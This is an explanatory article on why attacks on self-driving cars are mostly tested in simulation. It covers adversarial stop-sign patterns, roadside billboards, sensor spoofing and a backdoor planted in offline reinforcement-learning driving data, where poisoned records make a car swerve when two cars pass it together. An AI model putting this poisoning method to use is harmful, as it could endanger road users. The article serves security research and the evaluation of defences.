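# Why attacks on self-driving cars are rarely tested on real vehicles

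## Attacks on driving systems and the places they can be tested

An adversarial attack on a driving system deliberately changes what the system senses, or the data used to train it, to make the vehicle act wrongly. For example, a patterned sticker can keep a camera system from recognising a stop sign, and a laser aimed at a car's LiDAR, the scanner that measures distance with light, can make it register an obstacle on an empty road. In the survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) date the first work of this kind to 2017 and describe exponential growth from 2019. Few of the researchers who developed these attacks tried them on a full-size car that was driving itself.

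Attacks on driving systems are worth studying because they could cause crashes, but a test must not create that danger. Showing that a sticker changes a sign detector's output shows little about whether it would cause a crash. To show that the sticker makes a car run a stop sign, a researcher has to let a car run one. The number of vehicles that could be attacked is also rising. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported in October that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 4,000 vehicles and intended to have 20,000 by the end of 2027.

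These vehicles differ in how much of the driving they leave to a human. The engineering body SAE grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Levels 1 and 2, called driver assistance, the system steers, controls speed or does both, but a human must supervise throughout. A self-driving car, at Level 4, drives without human supervision within set conditions, such as one mapped city. Some tests use a production car, as sold to the public, and others use a research vehicle that a laboratory has fitted with its own sensors and computers.

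### From camera frame to steering

As a self-driving car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph, its camera captures a stream of still images, or frames, often 30 a second. In each frame, a neural network performs detection, drawing a box around every object it finds and labeling it "stop sign" or "pedestrian", for example. Tracking then links the boxes from frame to frame, so the system can still estimate where the sign is when the detector briefly misses it. Prediction estimates where moving objects will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, here a smooth stop at the line, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Meanwhile, localization works out where the car itself is.

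An end-to-end design replaces most of that chain with a single neural network that turns sensor readings into driving commands. Shen and colleagues reported in 2022 that industry-grade systems overwhelmingly kept the separate modules, because engineers can debug them more easily and write fixed safety rules between them, while end-to-end networks were used for demonstrations. That account is now dated, since *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lists Openpilot, a driver-assistance system for ordinary cars, as an end-to-end design.

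In a chain of modules, a later module can compensate for an earlier one's mistake, so an attack that fools the detector may not change how the car drives. A single network has no later module to correct its mistakes, but its next decision, a fraction of a second later, may still undo the last one.

The rule that such a network learns is its policy: it turns what the car senses into steering, throttle and braking. One way to obtain a policy is reinforcement learning, in which engineers attach a number, the reward, to each moment of driving, and an algorithm searches for the policy that collects the most. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, write the quantity to be maximised as

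$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ the situation at time $t$, $a_t$ the action the car takes in it, and $r$ the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) the algorithm works only from a fixed set of recorded drives and rewards. Nothing drives during training, which is safe and cheap, but it also means that whoever can alter the recordings can alter the driver.

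### Three routes of attack

Most published attacks alter what the car senses while it is on the road. The attacker may change the scene with a sticker, a poster or an oddly shaped object, or interfere directly with a sensor using a laser or a false GPS signal. Security researchers call this evasion. It requires no access to the vehicle, but the attacker often needs a copy of the neural network, or something close to it, to work out which pattern will succeed.

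Poisoning happens much earlier, in the training data. It usually creates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that occurs only when a chosen cue, the trigger, appears. In Chen and colleagues' main example, the trigger is two cars overtaking the victim at the same moment, and the target action, the manoeuvre the attacker wants, is a sudden left turn. Without the trigger the car drives normally, so an ordinary road test would be unlikely to expose the problem. Researchers disagree about how easily an attacker could gain access to the data. Chen and colleagues suppose a dishonest employee at an outside firm that labels recordings for carmakers. Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024), in *Crash Course*, leave poisoning out of their review because, they argue, carmakers will have to produce and check their own datasets.

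The remaining route is through the car's internal network, the wiring and software that carry messages between its sensors, computers and controls. An intruder there can rewrite a steering command without fooling any neural network, so this is ordinary computer intrusion. Some evasion attacks would also need this access. The classic laboratory attack alters a picture with noise too faint for a person to notice, and Marchiori and colleagues point out that such noise is very hard to put on a real street sign. The attacker would have to change the camera's images inside the car, which requires control of its internal network. A result obtained by editing image files therefore makes the large assumption that the attacker already has that control.

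### Testing a part and testing the whole

A component-level test examines one part of the driving system on its own. For a sign detector, it usually measures the share of frames in which the detector misses the sign. A system-level test runs every part together and measures what the whole vehicle does, such as whether it collides with something or crosses a stop line.

An attack can hide a stop sign from a detector without making a simulated car run it, as Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*. They printed full-size stop signs with the patterns of three published attacks, filmed them from along the road at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and ran the footage through four detectors. Averaged over all distances, the attacks hid the sign in between 5.2% and 71.2% of cases, depending on the attack and the detector.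 The team then tested a complete driving system in a simulator, where it approached a stop sign ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph while software randomly deleted sign detections at the rates measured from the footage. The car did not run the sign in any of these tests.

At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to stop. The detector still found one of the attacked signs in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, so the tracker was already following the sign before the car reached the last point where it could brake in time. Most of the attack's successes came further away, when the car still had time to detect the sign and stop.

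That result is only partly reassuring. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks around the car's braking distance, the rate of violations rose by around 70%. The simulation also treated each missed detection as independent of the others. On a real road, misses may come several in a row, which a tracker handles less well.

Tests also differ in whether they are open or closed loop. In a closed loop, the system's decisions move the car and so change what it senses next. *Closed-Loop Testing* (Herzner and Gonzalez-Arjona, 2019) describes this as feeding the output of the system under test back into the test environment. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) presents a closed-loop simulation platform for end-to-end systems. The platform generates camera images, the driving network plans a path, the simulator moves the car along that path, and the platform generates the next images from the new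 position.

In an open-loop test, the driving system's outputs have no effect on the recording it is shown. Steering errors that would accumulate on a road therefore look the same as errors that would cancel each other out. *AD²* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks that disturb a car's cameras, describes closed-loop evaluation as still rare in research on attacks against autonomous driving.

### Eight test settings

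Researchers can choose among eight broad settings, listed roughly from the least realistic to the most:

| Setting | What is real | What is simulated or missing | Loop | Who could be hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Sensor readings from an earlier drive | Any effect of the system's decisions; often the attack too, edited into the images | Open | Nobody |
| Simulator | The driving software | Sensors, car, road and traffic | Usually closed | Nobody |
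| Bench hardware | An onboard computer or sensor on a laboratory table | The moving car and most of its surroundings | Either | Laboratory staff, for instance from lasers |
| Model car | A small vehicle with a camera, on a small track | The weight and speed of a road car, and usually its full software | Closed | Hardly anyone |
| Parked car | A full-size car and its sensors | Motion | Open | People close by, if the car moves unexpectedly |
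| Drive-past filming | The road, the altered object and a camera in a moving car | Control by the driving system, since a human drives | Open | The people in the car and other road users, at about the risk of ordinary driving |
| Closed track | A full-size car that steers or brakes itself | Public traffic; often dummies in place of people | Closed | The safety driver, passengers and track staff |
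| Public road | Everything | Nothing | Closed | Anyone on or near the road |

A closed track is a test road that the public cannot enter, and a safety driver is a person in the test car who is ready to take over. Some laboratories combine real and simulated settings in vehicle-in-the-loop tests, where a real car moves while some or all of its surroundings are simulated.

Herzner and Gonzalez-Arjona (2019), in *SiL (Software in the Loop)*, recommend simulation for situations "too risky or too rare in reality", and attacks on driving systems are usually both. They add that the model of the environment must contain every relevant detail, which is hard to achieve when an attack may depend on how ink looks at dusk or how a particular lens blurs the image.

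Tests on model cars involve real light and real motion at little risk. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, ran five kinds of attack on small research vehicles at 1 to 2 metres a second, in runs of 13 seconds. *Beyond Crash* (2026) combines a simulator benchmark with a hobbyist Donkey Car on indoor tracks. A two-kilogram model at 2 metres a second carries 4 joules of kinetic energy, while a 1,500-kilogram car at 30 mph carries about 135,000. This difference makes the model safe to crash, but it also means that the model's braking distance doesn't apply to a full-size car. Braking distance decided the outcome in the stop-sign experiment.

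The more realistic settings on the list are not always closed-loop. Tests with a parked car or a filmed drive-past involve a full-size vehicle, but they are fairly safe because the driving system under test does not control the car. When the system does control a full-size car, the only settings left are the track and the road.

Regulators use a shorter version of the same ladder for ordinary safety approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, describes a proposed UN regulation that would require manufacturers to validate automated driving systems through virtual, track and real-world testing. UN News (2026) reported that the new UN rules also require test environments, including virtual tools, to meet strict credibility criteria. A manufacturer therefore has to show that its simulator is credible, as well as that its car passed the simulated tests.

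### DeepBillboard, a drive-past test

*DeepBillboard* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018), an early study that used drive-past filming, tested whether a printed advertisement beside the road could mislead a car's steering. The target was an end-to-end network, based on NVIDIA's DAVE design, that takes a camera image and returns a steering angle.

The team set up a six-by-four-foot board beside a straight campus road. A person drove towards it at 10 mph while a camera behind the windscreen recorded the approach, starting about 100 feet from the board. From these films the researchers computed a pattern meant to push the steering to one side in as many frames as possible. They printed it, put it on the board, and filmed another drive past at 20 mph. They did this in sun, under cloud and at dusk, with one pattern for a left error and another for a right error. The network processed the test films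 only afterwards, frame by frame, and the researchers compared its steering angles with a baseline without the pattern.

To decide which errors would be dangerous, they converted angle into distance:

$$d = v \cdot t \cdot \sin(\alpha' - \alpha)$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $t$ the time, $\alpha$ the baseline steering angle and $\alpha'$ the misled one. At 20 mph a car covers about 2.95 metres in 0.33 seconds, the time a 30-frame-a-second camera takes to record ten frames. The sine of 19.8 degrees is about 0.34, and multiplying it by that distance gives one metre. Zhou and colleagues therefore used 19.8 degrees as their threshold, and 268 of 900 frames exceeded it.

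The total combines widely varying results. At dusk, the left-turning board pushed the steering error over the threshold in every frame, and the error averaged 26.44 degrees. Under cloud, no frame exceeded the threshold and the average was 4.86 degrees. The metre is also an inference. It assumes that the error persists for all ten frames and that the car's direction of travel changes at once by the full steering error, but a real car turns gradually after its wheels do. Zhou and colleagues also note that a self-driving car would probably process only some of the frames and take a majority vote among them.

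The network was never connected to a steering wheel. A human drove each time and the network's outputs were computed later, so no car swerved. If the network had been steering, its first wrong turn would have changed the camera's view of the road and the board, and the following frames might have corrected the error or made it worse. The researchers wrote that a strict test would need autonomous vehicles, which they lacked. They tried to compensate by filming routes shifted to the left and right, along with some deliberately abnormal driving.

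Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues later used DeepBillboard as one of three reference papers for tuning their literature search. But they left it out of their taxonomy of system-level attacks, which excludes studies that mounted cameras on manually driven cars.

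## How few studies use real vehicles: the 2022 survey and its simulation platform

DeepBillboard was not tested on a self-driving car because the researchers had none, and few later studies used one. Shen and colleagues counted how many did in their 2022 survey. They searched the leading conferences in security, computer vision, machine learning and robotics from 2017 to 2021, added some well-known papers from elsewhere, and kept 53. Of these, 48 presented attacks and eight presented defences, including a few that did both.

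Shen and colleagues left out papers that altered digital images without explaining how an attacker could produce the same change on a road. The share of realistic tests is therefore probably lower across all published work on fooling driving systems than in their sample.

### Three real-vehicle studies among 53 papers

The survey's percentages are based on 63 entries rather than 53 papers, because a paper that attacks several components appears more than once in its tables. Component-level tests appear in 90.5% of the entries and system-level tests in 25.4% (16). Ten entries have both, and 47 have only a component-level test. For camera object detection, the most heavily studied target, 7.4% of entries have a system-level test.

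Shen and colleagues used other researchers' surveys to compare driving research with two neighbouring fields, and concluded that it lags behind. All the surveyed studies of attacks on drones included system-level testing, as did 94% of those on speech and speaker recognition. But a small drone is cheap to crash, and a researcher can attack a voice assistant by playing a sound in a room. One would expect such a gap if cost and danger keep researchers away from cars.

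Most of the system-level tests took place in simulators. In a separate table of methods, Shen and colleagues list eight works that used simulation and three that used a real vehicle. The total is 11 rather than 16, partly because the other table repeats some entries. One study, of tampering with the messages between a driving system's programs, appears there under three components. The table of methods omits that study, so the two tables do not match exactly.

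Three of the 53 papers, under 6%, tested attacks on real vehicles. Two of them attacked driver assistance in Teslas, and the third attacked the radar of a research self-driving car. A test counted as a real-vehicle test only if the driving system controlled at least part of the car's motion. In one of the Tesla studies, the system controlled only the steering.

### Money, access and danger

Shen and colleagues put the price of a self-driving test vehicle at about $250,000, which they call unaffordable for most academic groups. The figure comes from a Quartz news article about converting an ordinary car, so it is a rough guide. A production car with driver assistance costs far less, which may be why two of the three real-vehicle studies used one.

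A laboratory that has a car still needs a place to drive it and the time and engineers to prepare each test. It also has to accept the risk, since most of these attacks aim to make a car crash or break a traffic rule.

Cost can't be the whole explanation, because the survey team chose to work mainly in simulation even though it had access to two vehicles with Level 4 sensors. One was a bare chassis the size of a car, and the other was a converted Lincoln MKZ. The team reserved them for making the simulator more accurate and for exceptional cases where a scene was safe and easy to set up.

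Two other findings in the survey point to further obstacles, although Shen and colleagues do not present them as reasons for avoiding real cars. Two-thirds of the attacks assumed that the attacker knew everything about the driving system, including the inner workings of its neural networks, and buying a production car does not give a researcher that knowledge. Published attacks are also hard to reproduce. Only seven of 34 papers from security conferences came with code, and among 12 attacks on sensors, only one did. Researchers who wanted to try another group's attack on a car would often have to rebuild the attack first.

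Simulation has its own costs. Researchers have to modify the simulator so that it can show a doctored road surface, for example, or a false sensor signal. Even so, Shen and colleagues judged it better than a real vehicle on five of six criteria:

| Criterion | Better method | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Real vehicle | The actual car, sensors and surroundings are all part of the test |
| Affordability | Simulation | It needs no vehicle or test track |
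| Safety | Simulation | A simulated crash hurts nobody |
| Flexibility | Simulation | Researchers can easily change the scene and deploy an attack |
| Efficiency | Simulation | Each round of tests takes much less time |
| Reproducibility | Simulation | Another group can run the same test again |

The five advantages make simulation practical, but they do not show that its results hold on a road. That depends on fidelity.

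### PASS and the stop-sign experiment

The survey team built a shared test platform called the Platform for Autonomous driving Safety and Security (PASS). A software bridge carries sensor readings from a simulator to the driving system and driving commands back to the simulator. Researchers can introduce an attack by placing an object in the simulated scene, altering sensor readings on the bridge, or replacing a component of the driving system. PASS then records how the attack affects the targeted component and the vehicle. Shen and colleagues wanted many groups to use PASS because system-level results are comparable only when the road, speed and measurement method are the same.

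They tried PASS on attacks that hide stop signs, the most studied type. None of the stop-sign papers in their survey had included a system-level test. They chose three attacks:

- ShapeShifter, which they generated with its authors' public code. It fooled the detector in 12 of 15 test positions, against 11 in the original paper.
- Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), which they rebuilt. It hid the sign in 66.4% of frames, against 63.5% in the original.
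- Seeing Isn't Believing (SIB), which they could not reproduce at full strength. They imitated it by deleting detections at the rates its authors had published.

A simulated car then approached a stop sign on a straight city road. The team tested 45 combinations of five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, three times of day and three kinds of weather. RP2 and SIB never caused a violation. ShapeShifter caused violations only at 10 mph, and the car always stopped at 15 to 30 mph, the more usual speeds on such roads. Yet ShapeShifter hid the sign from the detector in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres.

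Tracking explains the difference. The simulated driving system processed 20 frames a second. The tracker began to follow the sign once the detector had found it in four frames, and dropped it only after 40 consecutive misses, or two seconds. A single detection restarted the count. By the time the car was close enough for the attack to work, the tracker was usually already following the sign, so the car kept braking.

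The effect of speed follows from the distance the car covers while the count runs. The planner braked at 3.4 metres per second squared. For the tracker to drop a sign it was already following before the car began to brake, the attack had to start working at a distance of at least

$$d = 2v + \frac{v^2}{2\times 3.4}$$

where $v$ is the speed in metres per second. The first term is the distance covered in two seconds and the second is the braking distance. At 10 mph, $d$ is about 12 metres, close to the range where ShapeShifter worked best. At 30 mph it is about 53 metres. ShapeShifter was weaker at longer range: over the last 30 metres as a whole, it hid the sign in only about 70% of frames.

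Even at 10 mph, the attack's success depended on the design of the driving system. Shen and colleagues tested three versions, one of which also took the positions of stop signs from a detailed digital map. With that version, the car stopped at 10 mph too, because fooling the camera doesn't change the map.

*PASS* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a public contest with similar results. Teams designed patterns for the side of a truck to make a simulated self-driving car fail to detect the truck and hit it. One pattern fooled the detector more than 60% of the time but caused no crash, because the car was also tracking the truck. A few patterns hid the truck long enough to overcome the tracking, and the car drove into it.

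### How closely the simulator matched the road

Shen and colleagues argue that simulation's loss of fidelity is tolerable, and they ran a physical experiment to support this. They printed a ShapeShifter pattern, fixed it over a portable stop sign, and reserved a dead-end, single-lane road with their institute's permission. They drove a vehicle towards the sign at 10 mph from 300 feet away while an iPhone on the windscreen filmed the approach. They made 20 drives, with the sign in different places, and one matching drive in the simulator.

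They then ran the detector on every frame and compared its confidence that it was seeing a stop sign. For each physical drive they calculated Pearson's correlation with the simulated one:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the detector's confidence in frame $i$ of the simulated drive, $y_i$ is its confidence in the matching frame of the physical drive, and the bars mark averages. A value of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The correlation averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.80. Shen and colleagues treat anything above 0.5 as strong and conclude that the simulator is faithful enough for this kind of security research.

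The result is encouraging for one detector facing one attack at one low speed, but it is much weaker evidence about driving. A correlation of 0.75 means that a straight-line relation with the simulated drive accounts for about 56% of the variation in the physical one. Some of that agreement may come from the car approaching the sign, which grows larger in the picture both on the road and in the simulator.

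Correlation also ignores constant differences. The detector in this experiment reported a sign when its confidence reached 0.3. If its confidence were always 0.2 higher on the road than in the simulator, the correlation would be 1, but a sign that scored 0.2 in the simulator, and so was missed, would score 0.4 on the road and be detected.

Most importantly, the experiment did not compare how the vehicles behaved. The phone recorded the scene and the detector analysed the footage, but the driving system did not use those detections to brake. The test therefore left out the vehicle's weight, the delay in its brakes and the movement of its camera as it slows down. To check the simulator's finding that the car stops, the team would have needed a real car whose driving system controlled the brakes.

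Shen and colleagues also argue that simulators are improving because the whole industry needs them, and that a practical attack should survive a change of surroundings, so moving it into a simulator is a fair test of its strength. But a printed pattern might fail in a simulator because the software draws its colours badly, and still work on a street. Researchers who relied on the simulator result would then dismiss a real danger.

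### When attacks do affect the vehicle

The stop-sign experiment by Wang and colleagues avoided the problem of poorly rendered colours because its detection failures came from footage of real printed signs. Wang, Luo and colleagues, in a conference poster, name PASS as the platform they used.

Shen and colleagues' finding that the published attacks never made the car run the stop sign does not hold for all brakes and trackers. Wang and colleagues tested one of the attacks at 35 mph with different settings for both. When the car braked hard, at 6 metres per second squared, the attack never caused a violation. At a gentler 3.4 metres per second squared, it succeeded in 20% of runs with tracker settings from Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, and in 50% with settings from Autoware, an open-source driving system. A car that brakes gently has to start further from the sign,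 where this attack was more effective. Apollo's tracker also dropped an object after six missed frames and Autoware's after five, while the tracker in Shen and colleagues' experiment waited for 40.

The outcome therefore depends on details of a commercial car that outsiders generally do not know. A researcher who guesses them wrongly could report a dangerous attack as harmless, or the reverse.

Wang and colleagues also showed how much more effective an attack can be when its design accounts for the whole vehicle. Hiding a sign makes no difference once the car is too close to stop in time, yet earlier attackers tried to fool the detector at every distance equally. The redesigned attacks concentrated on the stretch of road where the car still has to decide whether to stop, and on the sizes at which the sign most often appears to an approaching camera.

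The rise of about 70% in violations was an average of very different results. Against the detector YOLOv5, the redesigned attack succeeded in all ten runs at 35 mph and in eight of ten at 30 mph. At 25 mph it succeeded in one of ten, and only after an extra adjustment. A car at 25 mph brakes later, when the sign is closer and harder to hide.

Stop signs may also be a favourable case for the driving system, because another attack that worked on a single component did sometimes cause crashes in simulation. The same team tested a published T-shirt pattern meant to hide a pedestrian. Without redesign, the pattern led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs, and in every run at 30 and 35 mph against the older detector YOLOv2. With the redesign, the average collision rate rose to about 82%.

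Nobody tested any of these attacks by driving a real car. Wang and colleagues write that the attacks' effect on real driving systems in the physical world "remains unclear", and they leave tests on commercial systems such as Tesla's to future work.

### The evidence since 2022

A more recent survey, *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025; since revised), found another gap between tests and real vehicles. It analysed 121 papers from 2015 to 2025 on self-driving cars, ground robots and drones to examine how a sensor error travels through the driving system and whether it can reach the wheels.

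Many vehicles combine data from cameras, LiDAR and radar, a method called sensor fusion. If an attacker erases a pedestrian from the LiDAR data, the camera data may still show the person. Yet researchers had tested only four of 59 attacks on object detection or localization against a system with sensor fusion, so it is unclear whether the other 55 would work on these vehicles.

Zhang and colleagues found that many attacks also have to keep working over consecutive frames, for the same reason that ShapeShifter did. In one study of attacks on prediction, sustaining an error over six frames was much harder than causing one in a single frame. Movement, weather and the attacker's imperfect knowledge of the vehicle make attacks harder to sustain outside the laboratory.

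Later modules can also make an error worse. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a laser that makes a LiDAR register a vehicle that isn't there. Such a ghost is hard to create with current equipment within about five metres of the car, where it would trigger an emergency stop directly. But if the ghost appears further away and moves, the prediction module may predict that it will cross the car's path, and the planner may brake hard. A component-level test that measured only the ghost's position would make this attack look weaker than it is.

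These conclusions rest mostly on expert analysis. Two specialists independently diagrammed how each attack's error could spread, then settled their differences. The method can identify attacks that are unlikely to work, but it can't establish how often a car would crash. The survey also leaves out end-to-end driving networks.

Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the 2022 count of real-vehicle tests, and no later survey appears to have done so. The closest recent figure is for ordinary safety testing. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025), a review of research on rare and dangerous driving situations, reports that 11.6% of the studies it covers address how realistic simulation is or the gap between simulation and the road. Many of the others use standard simulators as they are. The review also finds that many studies still focus on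 single components.

Individual attack papers from 2026 follow the older pattern. *UniAda* (2026) tests an attack on three end-to-end driving networks with 14 recorded videos, seven from simulators and seven from real roads. The attack can alter any part of the image. The test is open-loop, like DeepBillboard's eight years earlier, but it uses no printed object beside the road.

*AD²* goes further by letting the attacked networks drive. It tests three published attacks in a closed-loop simulator, on a 1,130-metre route through dense traffic, and measures how far each car gets, which rules it breaks and how far it strays from the centre of its lane. The paper leaves tests on a real vehicle to a possible follow-up study, because covering a variety of situations that way would be "expensive and demanding".

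## A hidden trigger in an offline-RL driver, tested only in simulation

Chen and colleagues also tested their attack only in a simulator. They trained driving policies to turn or brake suddenly when nearby cars moved in a particular pattern, and they cited the engineering work and the risk of harm as reasons for not trying this on a road. The trigger might be simple to stage, since it consists only of other cars overtaking, but the victim car would then turn or brake suddenly near them.

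Earlier work on backdoors in offline RL used a trigger that is hard to produce in the physical world. In *BAFFLE* (2022), Gong, Yang and colleagues altered 10% of the records in four datasets, three for simulated robots and one for driving in the simulator CARLA, and trained policies on them with nine algorithms. In the driving task, the trigger was a small white square in the top-left corner of the camera image. When it appeared for 20 time steps, the policies' driving score fell by 47.4% on average. Without it, the altered data lowered the score by less than 1%. A real roadside sign would move through the picture as the car approached, so an attacker would need access to the lens or the camera's data to keep the square in one corner. Chen and colleagues wanted a trigger that an outsider could produce from the next lane.

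### How altered drives create the backdoor

Each record in an offline-RL dataset contains a situation, the action the car took and the reward it received. The attacker adds drives in which the chosen pattern of cars appears, replaces the recorded action with the target action, a sudden left turn, and gives it a high reward. An algorithm trained to maximize reward then learns to make that turn when the pattern appears. Because the car doesn't drive during training, it never has the crash that would correct this. In the main experiments, the attacker poisoned 10% of the data.

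The attack needs many examples of two cars moving in close coordination, so Chen and colleagues generated them automatically. Simple rule-based programs drove the attacking cars in the simulator, and a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens when, checked each attempt. For two cars passing the victim together, the formula has roughly this form:

$$\Phi=\mathbf{F}_{[t_1,t_2]}(\text{car 1 is in }R_1)\ \wedge\ \mathbf{F}_{[t_1,t_2]}(\text{car 2 is in }R_2)$$

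Here $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some moment between $t_1$ and $t_2$", $\wedge$ means "and", and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the areas the two cars must reach. Software scored how well each attempt satisfied the formula, and the team varied the starting positions and speeds until some attempts succeeded.

At first the policies reacted too readily, turning left even when only one car passed. The team therefore added training drives in which the trigger almost appeared and the victim car kept driving correctly. On the medium and hard levels, these near misses made the victim car fail in 78% to 100% of drives without the extra training and in 9% to 13% with it.

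The attack assumes considerable access, since the attacker must be able to change the recorded steering commands and rewards. To show that outsiders handle driving data, Chen and colleagues note that the public datasets nuScenes and PandaSet credit the labelling company Scale AI, and that another dataset used Amazon's crowdworkers. But a contractor who labels the paths of vehicles does not necessarily control the commands and rewards.

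### Results with and without the trigger

The experiments took place in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, where the car had to reach a destination without crashing. The task had three levels, and the harder maps included crossroads and roundabouts. There were three triggers:

- **Paired pass:** two cars pass the victim at the same time, one on each side.
- **Pass and overtake:** one car passes on one side while another overtakes.
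- **Brake and overtake:** a car ahead on the left brakes suddenly while another overtakes.

The main measure was the mission violation rate, the share of drives in which the car failed to reach its destination safely. The table gives the rates for a sudden left turn, with 100 drives behind each figure:

| Level | Trigger | Clean policy | Backdoored policy, no trigger | Backdoored policy, trigger present |
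|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Paired pass | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Easy | Pass and overtake | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Easy | Brake and overtake | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Medium | Paired pass | 23% | 15% | 100% |
| Medium | Pass and overtake | 23% | 21% | 89% |
| Medium | Brake and overtake | 23% | 34% | 73% |
| Hard | Paired pass | 18% | 33% | 100% |
| Hard | Pass and overtake | 18% | 29% | 100% |
| Hard | Brake and overtake | 18% | 21% | 56% |

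These rates amount to 808 failed missions in 900 drives with the trigger present. Without it, the backdoored policies failed about 153 times in 900, or 17%, compared with an average of 14% for the clean policy. When the target action was sudden braking, the failure rates with the trigger present imply 742 failures in 900 drives.

A mission counts as failed whether the car crashes or brakes to a halt and never arrives, and the paper does not separate the two outcomes in its main results. Some of the triggered failures would have happened without the trigger. On the hard level, for example, the brake-and-overtake trigger raised the failure rate from 21% to 56%.

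The trigger's effect also depends on the training algorithm. The table shows results for Coptidice, the algorithm that performed best on these tasks. On the hard level, a policy trained with behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, failed in 31% of drives with the trigger and 35% without it, so the trigger had no visible effect on failures there.

### Two reasons for staying in simulation

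In an appendix on physical deployment, Chen and colleagues leave a real-world test to future work because it would require "a large-scale experiment with many engineering efforts". They say their aim is a proof of concept and consider simulation enough for that. In an appendix on ethics, they present testing only in simulation as a safeguard against unintended harm.

More money and engineers would remove the first obstacle, but a sudden left turn would be just as dangerous. A follow-up study on a real car would still have to address the ethical concern, and the paper contains no solution to it.

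The engineering concern is well founded. The Nashville highway experiment shows that putting even a harmless learned policy into production cars takes a great deal of work. This policy would also need improvement before anyone let it drive a real car, since even the clean version failed about one drive in five on the medium and hard levels.

Chen and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no existing work had included a physical evaluation. That may be true of triggers made from other cars' movements, but other backdoors in driving systems had been tested on real vehicles. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022), which they cite, describes a backdoor in networks that find lane markings. Its trigger was two traffic cones, which are much easier to arrange than two moving cars. In tests on two unmanned vehicles, the altered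 network made a vehicle cross its lane and hit a roadside bush.

### Whether the triggers would work on a road

Chen and colleagues did not test a real car, but they argue that their triggers are "realizable in the physical world" because the simulated attacking cars obey the dynamics of real vehicles. This is good evidence only that real cars could follow the same paths. They found more direct evidence of this in the NGSIM dataset of vehicle movements filmed on American roads in 2005 and 2006, where ordinary drivers occasionally produced all three patterns by chance.

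But the attack also requires the victim policy to recognise the pattern, which the simulator made easy. At each step, the policy received a state vector, a list of 259 numbers describing the car's steering, heading and speed, the direction of the next points on its route, and the distances to vehicles within 50 metres. MetaDrive calculated these values from its own record of where everything was. The policy never processed a camera image or a raw LiDAR scan, although Chen and colleagues call the system end-to-end.

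A real car has to estimate those distances from imperfect measurements. A van may hide one attacking car for half a second, or the perception software may register the two cars at slightly different times. The training on near misses could make these errors matter more, because it taught the policy to ignore patterns that were almost right. If an error makes a true trigger look like a near miss, the car may keep driving normally.

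The team also tested the backdoor in simulated fog and rain. For fog, they deleted 5% of the LiDAR values at random, and the car still failed in 89% of triggered drives on the medium level, against 39% without the trigger. For rain, they reduced the tyres' grip, and the rates were 100% and 45%. These results suggest that the backdoor tolerates scattered gaps in the data and a slippery road, but they provide less evidence about how it would handle an error that removes a whole vehicle from view.

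An attack that succeeds in simulation may not work on hardware. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) reports backdoors that triggered harmful behaviour in real robots. But in the main experiment of *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), three older attacks worked in only 21% to 57% of trials on a small wheeled robot.

### What a matching road test would involve

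To repeat the main experiment on real roads, a team would need 900 drives with the trigger, each involving a victim car and two attacking cars in close formation, and 900 drives without it for comparison. If the simulator's rates held, about 808 of the triggered drives would fail.

Companies testing automated cars in California reported ten accidents over 460,097 miles of automated driving between September 2014 and November 2015, according to *Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016). Most were minor, and none were the automated car's fault. By comparison, if only one in ten of the 808 failures in the backdoor experiment were a collision, the experiment would cause about 80 collisions.

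A useful test could be far smaller. Suppose a team ran ten triggered drives and the car turned left in all of them. The lowest true success rate $p$ that is reasonably compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, follows from

$$p^{10}=0.05,\qquad p\approx 0.74$$

Ten independent drives would therefore be enough to show that the trigger works most of the time. The brake-and-overtake trigger, with its 56% failure rate on the hard level, would need more. But running fewer drives would not make each one safe, because the car swerves without warning whenever the attack succeeds.

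The trigger patterns also occur in ordinary traffic, so on a public road other drivers could set off the backdoor by accident, even on the way to the test. In the NGSIM recordings, the paired pass made up 0.13% of all passes, or about one in 770, and the other two patterns were rarer. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the triggers are inconspicuous. They also tried to limit the trigger to cars passing at a speed of 60, but the policy reacted at speeds from 25 to 80 mph. A car running this policy would be safe only where the test team controlled all the traffic.

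### How long a safety driver would have

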